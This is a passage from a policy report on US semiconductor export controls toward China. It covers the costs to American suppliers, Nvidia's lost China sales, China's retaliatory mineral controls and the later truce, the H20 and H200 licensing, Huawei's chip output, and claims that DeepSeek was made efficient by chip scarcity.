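Over the 20 days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell an average of 2.5 percent more than general market movements would predict, with no such fall in the ten days before. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and multiplying that by 156 gives the study's total of about $130 billion.

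That total is less certain than the percentage. If a 2.5 percent loss came to $857 million, the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so a few very large companies must account for much of the total. If their shares fell by less than 2.5 percent, the true total would be lower. Share prices also reflect the losses investors expect, and those expectations can be wrong in the first weeks.

The companies' accounts show that the losses were real, though. Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with other American companies that exported to China, in the same industry and of similar size, from three years before a listing to three years after. The affected suppliers did worse on most measures:

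| Measure | Change relative to similar companies |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6 percent |
| Number of employees | Down 6.6 percent |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Cash flow | Down by a fifth of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks also cut their term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods, but did not reduce their credit lines.

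The study may have made these effects look larger by leaving out some suppliers that a listing barely affected. Its comparison of accounts excluded 17 of the 156 cases because the supplier's shares had not fallen most on the customer's first listing. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results when they include every case.

In the three years after a listing, American suppliers gained no significant number of new buyers in the United States or in friendly countries to replace the lost sales. The controls also hurt Chinese companies that BIS had not listed. Suppliers ended relationships with them 50 to 75 percent more often than similar exporters did, and took on far fewer new Chinese customers. They probably feared that a customer would resell the goods to a listed company, for which the supplier could be liable, and that BIS would list that customer next.

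These results are only a rough guide to the AI chip rules. The affected suppliers mostly made electronics and industrial machinery, and nearly all the listings came before October 2022. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so a study of the chip rules would have no group of similar companies to compare Nvidia with. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, which examines the domestic cost of semiconductor controls, relies on the New York Fed study and on industry experts, so it doesn't independently confirm the study's results.

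Crosignani and colleagues don't weigh these losses against any gain in security, though they cite a theoretical model in which broad restrictions on semiconductors could make the country that imposes them better off overall. Shareholders lost the $130 billion, and whether that loss was worth it depends on what the listings prevented.

### Nvidia's losses in China

Nvidia earned 17 percent of its revenue from China when the AI Diffusion Rule came out, according to Fortune (2025). In its statement against the rule, the company said it looked forward to a return to the policies of Trump's first term. Its largest loss from the controls came three months into his second term, in April 2025, when the government began to require licences for the H20. Nvidia had chips in stock and had committed to buying parts for more. It took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter and reported that it had been unable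 to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s.

Nvidia's Chinese revenue fell from $5.5 billion in that quarter to $2.8 billion in the next. In November 2025 the White House blocked the B30A as well, though Nvidia had already sent samples to Chinese customers. Eastland reports that Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, but told investors to expect no revenue from there in future.

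Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that China's AI chip market could reach $50 billion in 2026. At $2.4 billion a quarter, Nvidia's sales there would be less than a fifth of that. But Huang was campaigning against the controls when he gave the estimate, and Chinese chipmakers would have won some of the market anyway. Beijing had also told Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's products, so American rules did not cause all of the lost sales.

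### Did lost sales reduce research spending?

Nvidia's accounts offer little support for the argument, often made by critics of the controls, that lost sales leave American chip companies with less money for research and so damage the technological lead the controls are meant to protect. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, just after the first chip controls, Nvidia had revenue of $27 billion and spent $7.3 billion on research and development. Two years later, it had revenue of $130 billion and spent $12.9 billion.

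Nvidia's research spending rose by three quarters, but fell from 27 percent of revenue to 10 percent. The company had the money to spend much more. Even without its $17 billion of Chinese sales in the second of those years, its revenue would have been four times that of the first. Those Chinese sales had nearly tripled under the controls, largely because Nvidia kept designing chips it could still export.

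The comparison can't show how much Nvidia would have spent without controls. Its growth came from an AI boom that had little to do with export policy, and with an even larger Chinese business it might have hired even more engineers. But the boom also means that Nvidia could often sell elsewhere what it could not sell in China. In 2025 Nvidia helped defeat the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips over buyers in China. Such a law would matter only if there were too few chips for everyone.

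When chips are scarce, a company blocked from selling to China can make chips for another buyer instead. Switching is easiest before the chips are made. Few buyers outside China wanted the H20s in Nvidia's warehouses when stronger chips were available, so Nvidia had to write them off. Several months' notice would have reduced that loss but given Chinese companies time to stockpile.

The argument about research is more plausible for companies without a booming market to fall back on. The suppliers in the New York Fed study lost customers and did not replace them. However, their capital spending held up, and the study did not report their research spending. They could have cut research while maintaining capital spending, or cut sales staff and maintained both, and the published results don't show which.

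### Allies that sell chipmaking equipment

Some of the sales American companies lost went to their foreign competitors. Crosignani and colleagues found that a Chinese company's suppliers outside the United States gained revenue when BIS listed the company, and suppliers in countries allied with the US gained more. Their profits appeared to rise too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

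The study's main example is ASML, which sold more lithography machines to listed Chinese companies after American controls cut off US technology. The Dutch government restricted some of those exports only several years later, under heavy pressure from Washington. This was the worst arrangement for American toolmakers, which lost sales to a competitor while China still got much of the equipment.

An ally profits while it stays out of the controls and gives up sales when it joins. Japan, home of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, has required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. South Korea faces a different pressure because Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment in their memory chip factories in China. The US government can affect those factories through its own licences, whether or not the Korean government adopts similar rules.

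It is much harder to say what alignment has cost these companies. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. A tighter rule, such as the Match Act now before Congress, could still take away some or all of that revenue, but the figure doesn't measure what ASML has already lost. Chinese chipmakers also bought equipment early when they expected new controls, so a restriction can raise a toolmaker's sales before it reduces them.

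Washington needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan more than it needs Poland's. All four were in the AI Diffusion Rule's favoured group, so its caps gave them little reason to retaliate. If a future rule restricted chip sales to close allies too, the Carnegie Endowment thought Japan and the Netherlands could refuse further limits on chipmaking equipment. In the worst case, they could lift their existing limits, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. The United States could respond by applying its own law to foreign machines that contain or depend on American technology, but Carnegie thought doing so broadly would be risky. CERRE sees a slower reaction already under way in Europe, where Washington's heavy use of unilateral measures is strengthening the wish to depend less on the United States.

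## How did China respond to the controls, and to their relaxation?

The Chinese government responded to the chip controls partly by restricting exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers need. When the United States later allowed some stronger Nvidia chips back into China, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them and kept most of the chips out.

### The mineral controls

China dominates the supply of several minerals much as the United States and its allies dominate advanced chips. Rare earths are 17 elements, some of which go into strong magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China does about 70 percent of the world's rare earth refining according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), and more than 90 percent according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Manufacturers use gallium and germanium, two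 other metals, in semiconductors and solar panels.

The table lists China's four main sets of controls and what happened just before each one. The end date for the gallium suspension comes from Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

| Announced | What China restricted | What came just before | Status, 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Gallium and germanium: licence needed for every destination | Dutch limits on exports of chipmaking machines, 30 June | In force |
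| 3 December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials: ban on sales to the US, with tighter checks on graphite | US limits on fast memory chips and 140 additions to the Entity List, 2 December | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| 4 April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium: licence needed | New US tariffs on most of the world, 2 April | In force |
| 9 October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology and battery materials, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | The US Affiliates Rule, 30 September | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

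Beijing justified these measures on national security grounds, so the evidence that they were retaliation is largely their timing. That evidence is persuasive for December 2024, when the two governments' announcements came one day apart, and for October 2025. The April 2025 controls did the most damage of the four, but they were a response to tariffs and so aren't a side effect of chip policy.

The first measure interrupted trade only briefly. Chinese customs recorded no exports of gallium or germanium products in August 2023, when the licence requirement took effect, but buyers had stocked up in July and shipments resumed once officials began issuing licences. By late 2024 germanium cost roughly twice as much in Europe as it had before the controls. After the ban that December, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped, which suggests that traders were evading the ban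 by sending Chinese metal through third countries, a diversion problem like the one the United States faces with chips.

The rare earth licences of April 2025 caused shortages. In May, China exported about three quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of them. The price of dysprosium roughly tripled in Europe within weeks but rose far less inside China. The licences must explain most of the European increase, since a worldwide surge in demand would have raised both prices.

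The mineral controls hurt carmakers, who had no part in chip policy, more than they hurt the AI industry. AI chips consist mostly of silicon, and the controls did not visibly hold back Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

### The Affiliates Rule and the truce

BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to close a gap in its blacklists. A company on the Entity List could keep buying American technology through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. Dechert explains that the rule's 50 percent ownership test adds together the stakes of several listed companies. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 25 percent, their combined 55 percent subjects the firm to the same licence requirements as its owners. The test also counts indirect ownership and covers companies on a separate list of military buyers and some that the Treasury has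 sanctioned.

The rule could reach companies outside China. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on 30 September 2025, the day the rule was published, citing concerns about how the chief executive was running the company. Days later Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers on several continents ran short of parts. The Dutch government had its own reasons to step in, so the rule was at most one cause of the dispute.

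China's controls of 9 October applied for the first time to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a method borrowed from US rules that had long covered foreign products made with American chip technology. President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He then met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and the two governments agreed to a one-year truce that began in November.

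Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the central exchange, in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October restrictions on rare earths. Exame reports that China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, while the United States held back the 100 percent tariff and some others.

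In September 2026 the two sides extended the deal to 10 January 2027, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports. On 9 November both governments put the extension into effect. China's commerce ministry gave no details beyond the new date, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. BIS has not changed the text of the Affiliates Rule, and the rule's requirements will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

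### How chip controls became something to trade

The link between minerals and chips was visible before the truce. In July 2025, when the administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had made those sales part of its deal with China over rare earth magnets. The government had introduced the licence requirement for the H20 only three months earlier, on national security grounds.

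Once a government has traded away one control, both sides have reason to expect more trades. Beijing can restrict a mineral in the hope of getting a chip rule suspended, and Washington can keep a suspended rule on the books so that it can threaten to bring it back. Officials may also hesitate to use controls unrelated to the bargain. The truce coincided with the long pause in additions to the Entity List, and Reuters attributed the pause to a wish to avoid tension with Beijing.

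Both governments gave up a measure that was only weeks old, which left each roughly where it had been in September 2025. China kept its April licensing system for seven rare earths, but it did not simply win the exchange, because the United States kept its licence requirement for advanced chips.

Despite the truce, China proposed new export restrictions in October 2026 on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the list would ban exports of 14 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The ban would cover large AI models that are trained on what China classes as "core data" and then offered as services. Exporters had to start registering sales of the listed technologies immediately, although officials had not settled exactly what the list covered.

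A month later, the United States announced its remote access rule. The next day, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban.

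Washington adopted a major new chip rule despite the threat of mineral controls, and Beijing did not immediately carry out that threat. But the extension lasts only two months, and both of China's suspensions end in January, before existing data centres must comply with the remote access rule on 17 February. Beijing can therefore still retaliate before the rule has its main effect.

### From the H20 to the H200

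The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay under the earlier limits. Nvidia still recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter (Nvidia (2025)). After the government reversed course in July, Nvidia received its first licences in August.

That month the administration also announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. At the end of August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). The plan was legally weak because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

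On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, in return for a 25 percent payment to the United States. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20, whose sales the government had stopped eight months earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

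BIS put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. The rule's limits on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) were high enough to include chips already on sale. AMD's MI325X, for example, qualified with a TPP of 20,919.

Covington (2026) lists nine certifications that a seller had to give, three of which protected American buyers. The chip had to be on sale in the United States, exports could not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for American customers, and shipments of each model to China could not exceed half the number the seller had shipped to American customers since that model's launch. If Nvidia had delivered 800,000 H200s in the United States, for example, it could send 400,000 to China. This allowance would stop growing as American customers moved on to newer chips.

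Most of the other conditions concerned use. Sellers had to rule out military users, describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and name any remote users from eight countries and territories, including China.

The last condition, testing by an independent American laboratory, also enabled the government to collect the 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips shipped to China directly from abroad, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States first. A presidential proclamation issued the day after the rule put a 25 percent tariff on such imports, which let the government collect its share as an import duty rather than an export tax. Nvidia says it could not pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers.

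### Beijing says no to most of the chips

By August 2025 Chinese officials were pressing companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune (2025). The officials favoured domestic suppliers and had raised suspicions that the H20 contained hidden functions. Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20s under the new licences, compared with billions of dollars a quarter before April.

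In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them degraded products, and so had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia had little choice, because American law did not allow it to sell those customers anything better without a licence.

Beijing then took the same approach to the H200. The week BIS published its January rule, it reportedly told companies that it would allow H200 imports only in special cases such as university research. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But Chinese buyers now needed Beijing's permission as well as an American licence. By July, Nvidia had shipped only "a fraction" of the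 H200s that its licences allowed and had written off $0.4 billion for unsold stock and orders it no longer needed.

Beijing relaxed its position slightly over the summer. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running finished models.

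By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, the stockpile would hold nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's median estimate.

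That number is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the three months to 25 October, and less than $0.9 billion worth in the three months before. In China's unofficial market, an eight-chip H200 server had cost about $300,000 a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price:

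*$2.4 billion ÷ $37,500 = 64,000 chips*

*600,000 chips × $37,500 = $22.5 billion*

The first result fits the reports of about 10,000 chips for each of several companies, although Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that Nvidia's figure covers all licensed Hopper products. The second is far more than Nvidia has reported selling to China under licence. Nvidia may still own many of the chips in Hong Kong or have recorded their sale elsewhere. The estimate may also be wrong, because it came from two unnamed people.

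On 17 November Kress, standing in as chief executive during Jensen Huang's brief absence, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that China had largely refused the chips before Nvidia stopped selling them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia was also under pressure at home. On the day of Kress's statement, it set up a board committee on national security and export controls, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported. Chinese refusal explains why sales were low, but it may not be the only reason they ended just after a quarter of growth.

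### Does selling older chips keep China dependent?

Supporters of the H200 sales argued that the United States could more easily stay ahead of China if China kept buying American chips. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. Each Nvidia sale also deprives a Chinese competitor such as Huawei of revenue and of a customer who would have helped it find and fix faults. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, so the United States would keep its lead, and it could cut off the supply later. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

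Opponents of selling the H200 to China wanted to deprive Chinese AI developers of computing power. An H200 adds to that power as soon as it is installed, while any dependence on American chips takes years to build up and may never give Washington much influence. Although the H200 was an older chip, Chinese chips still could not match some of its abilities, particularly for training. In the opponents' view, China would use American chips until its own were adequate, then stop buying them.

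The supporters' argument depends on Chinese companies being free to choose their suppliers, but the Chinese government overruled the companies, and an American licence could not prevent that. The companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026 the unofficial price of an H200 server had tripled in a year to about $900,000. Some H200s were reaching the mainland through intermediaries, and smugglers who had once evaded American controls could now make money by getting around China's own restrictions.

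Beijing's conduct nevertheless supports part of the argument for selling the chips. Chinese officials would have had little reason to turn away computing power that their AI companies badly needed unless they thought Nvidia's sales harmed Chinese chipmakers. They apparently shared Huang's belief that the chips would create dependence, and refused most of them for that reason. Even if the argument is right about the effects of the sales, the policy may fail because Beijing has to allow sales that are meant to weaken it.

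Beijing's refusal kept out most of the computing power that opponents of the sales feared China would gain. The high unofficial price of the chips suggests that they would have been valuable, which supports the opponents' view of the risk. But the refusal also gave Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, which supporters of the sales had warned would result from American controls.

The plan that The Information described in July comes closest to the opponents' prediction. China would import American chips for training, where its own were weakest, and use domestic ones for the rest. The orders that Reuters reported in October are less consistent with this. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, at a total list price above $35 billion. If Beijing lets those cards in, its objection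 is to particular chips and not to Nvidia as a supplier. But as the H200 showed, the orders may not lead to deliveries.

Beijing may also have turned down the H200 to bargain for better chips. Nvidia had asked Washington for permission to sell China chips from its newer Blackwell generation. Trump has repeatedly said that he opposes such sales. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. If the act passes and Beijing still refuses the H200, bargaining will become a less likely explanation.

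The earlier American reversals probably mattered too. Within four months in 2025, the United States blocked Nvidia's previously unrestricted sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them under licence. A Chinese company planning its data centres around American chips had to allow for another change. The United States could impose controls alone, but restoring the trade also required Chinese buyers to trust that the supply would last.

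## Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking and more efficient AI models?

Chinese companies make far more AI chips than they did before October 2022, and Chinese AI models have stayed within months of the best American ones. Both might have happened without the controls, although critics cite them as signs that the policy backfired.

### What China would have done anyway

To measure the controls' effect, researchers would have to compare China today with a China that could still buy any chip and any chipmaking machine, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitute is to extend the trends from before October 2022 and look for a change, but those trends were already towards more Chinese chips and cheaper models.

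Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and a second in 2019 with 204 billion. A third, in May 2024, had 344 billion, according to AZR (2026), a website that tracks the industry. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The faster growth fits the idea that the controls made Beijing try harder, but three funds are too few to show that they did.

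Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, announced its Ascend series in October 2018, seven months before the United States put the company on the Entity List. A further US rule in 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC, which had been making its chips, so it had to turn to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC two years before the first AI chip controls. Any claim that export controls sped up Huawei's progress therefore needs to distinguish these earlier restrictions from the AI chip controls that began in 2022.

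Chinese chips had also been catching up in speed. In 2018 the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one, and the gap later shrank to about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A chip from the Chinese start-up Biren briefly took the lead in 2022. Biren relied on TSMC to make it, and TSMC reportedly stopped after the October 2022 rule, so in this case the controls held back a Chinese chip that already existed.

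Some of the controls also work against each other. A ban on chip sales gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, which can increase Chinese investment in chipmaking. A ban on chipmaking equipment limits what that investment produces and makes it harder for the chipmakers to supply those customers.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, and Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei is producing less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

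Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. One of its systems joins 384 chips over a fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a system due in late 2026 will join up to 8,192. In a network that large, distant chips have to share connections, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows them down.

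Many of Huawei's chips also depend on foreign parts. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by the memory it uses:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
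| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese HBM, though Epoch AI warns that the exact mix is uncertain. Half use slower memory, which is good enough for processing a user's question but less suited to generating the answer. The 910C's processor has often been made abroad too. Engineers who took a 910C apart found a TSMC-made processor, and Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024, despite the controls.

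### Chipmaking machines and memory

SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower, costs more and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that two-to-one advantage until at least 2030.

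For now, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculated that a large increase in Ascend production would need at most 20,000. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before the United States restricted sales, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

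SemiAnalysis expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Even then, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11 percent.

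Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips. That would be at least thirteen times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Where the forecasts of self-sufficiency come from

In August 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90 percent of China's market for high-end AI chips that year. The firm based the forecast, published in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), on checks with companies in the supply chain. Eight months earlier, it had expected about 50 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

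TrendForce put the Chinese suppliers' share at 45 percent in 2025 and expects their shipments to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026. If both figures count the same chips, a 2025 market of 100 chips would change like this:

*Chinese chips: 45 × 1.83 = 82*

*Total market, if those are 90 percent of it: 82 ÷ 0.9 = 91*

*Foreign chips: 91 − 82 = 9, down from 55*

If imports had stayed at 55, the same growth in Chinese output would have raised the Chinese share only to about 60 percent. Most of the forecast increase in share therefore comes from the collapse of imports, which Beijing encouraged. The total number of chips would shrink, and a country can have far too few chips even if it supplies 90 percent of its own market.

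It is also unclear whether the forecast will come true. *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi* (2026), a report on industry data in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, put Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market at 34 percent in the first half of 2026, with 678,000 units, and Huawei's at 28 percent. Even if Nvidia sold nothing more all year, China would have to install about 4.8 million other chips in the second half to bring Nvidia's full-year share down to 10 percent, which is more than the whole 2025 market of about 4 million. The two counts may cover different products, since TrendForce leaves out weaker chips.

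Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, said in the autumn that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, but conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Huawei has also made the most ambitious long-term forecast. It promises in its roadmap that stacking layers of circuitry will let it match, by 2031, the transistor density of a process several generations ahead of SMIC's. Huawei has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and does not plan to use stacking in an Ascend chip until 2030.

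At the other extreme, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* suggests that the United States could delay Chinese chip independence until the late 2030s. That forecast assumes strict enforcement and new controls on key equipment and components.

### How much computing power does China have?

Estimates of the American lead range from fivefold to sixteenfold, partly because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in a worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had 15 percent. Chinese secrecy makes such counts incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

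Customs and production records show a wider gap. Epoch AI calculates from them that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share was 60 to 63 percent a year between 2022 and 2024 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates the American lead at about sixteenfold in *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026).

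Chinese companies can also use computing power outside China. ChinaTalk estimated that they had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That was 14 percent of the roughly 20 million that the world's leading chip designers had supplied at the time.

The controls don't explain the whole gap, because American companies also spend much more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology giants would invest $764 billion in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion for four Chinese ones. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that both the controls and a shortage of capital limit Chinese AI developers (Chan). The two causes overlap, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants may invest less.

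### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

DeepSeek provided the best-known evidence that a shortage of chips leads to better methods. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run for its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

*2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million*

DeepSeek said its reported training cost left out earlier research and test runs, though many people later quoted the figure as the cost of the whole project.

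V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Researchers usually estimate training compute at six operations per weight used, per token:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP*

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In the same interview, he estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign developers to get the same result. If he was right, 21 months of chip controls had not yet made Chinese developers more efficient than the best foreign ones.

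Some of V3's methods suited the H800, which has slow links to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the model so that each token needed data from no more than four machines, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 cores to handle communication while the rest kept calculating. These methods recovered some of the performance lost to the slow links, but they aren't evidence that DeepSeek got further than it would have with better chips. They would have been useful on H100s too, because links between machines are slow in any cluster.

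Other savings came from ideas already in circulation. In 2017, Google researchers had described models that use only some of their weights for each token, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that AI scientists around the world already knew some of DeepSeek's methods.

Developers everywhere were also getting more out of each chip. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms become twice as efficient every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, or six times as much. The trend predicts almost exactly that saving:

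*2^(21 ÷ 8) = 6.2*

V3 performed better than the original GPT-4, so it was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. It looks much further ahead when compared with Llama 3.1, a model of similar ability that Meta released five months earlier. Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much as V3, while the trend predicts that five months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.5. But Llama 3.1 used all of its 405 billion weights for every token, which was an inefficient design even then.

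A faster estimate of the trend reverses the result. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the improvement at around 400 percent a year. At that rate, V3 should have needed about seventeen times less compute than GPT-4, so its actual sixfold saving falls short of the trend. V3 was an impressive model, but comparing one model with such an uncertain trend can't show that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient.

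### Traces of Nvidia's barred chips

In November 2026 the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs reported that six recent Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contained traces of Nvidia's barred Blackwell chips (Mahadik, 2026, *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*).

Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. The chip's cores generate these numbers in parallel, so the pattern they form depends partly on how many cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original pattern. The researchers generated the patterns that different chips would produce and looked for the one that matched each model's published weights. Two models matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and four matched versions with 152. Earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's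 older Hopper generation, which includes the H800.

Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips. The researchers also reproduced two of the Chinese patterns on real Blackwell chips. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the only alternative they could find was specially configured AMD hardware, which is also restricted. They considered it very unlikely for five of the six Chinese models and ruled it out for the sixth.

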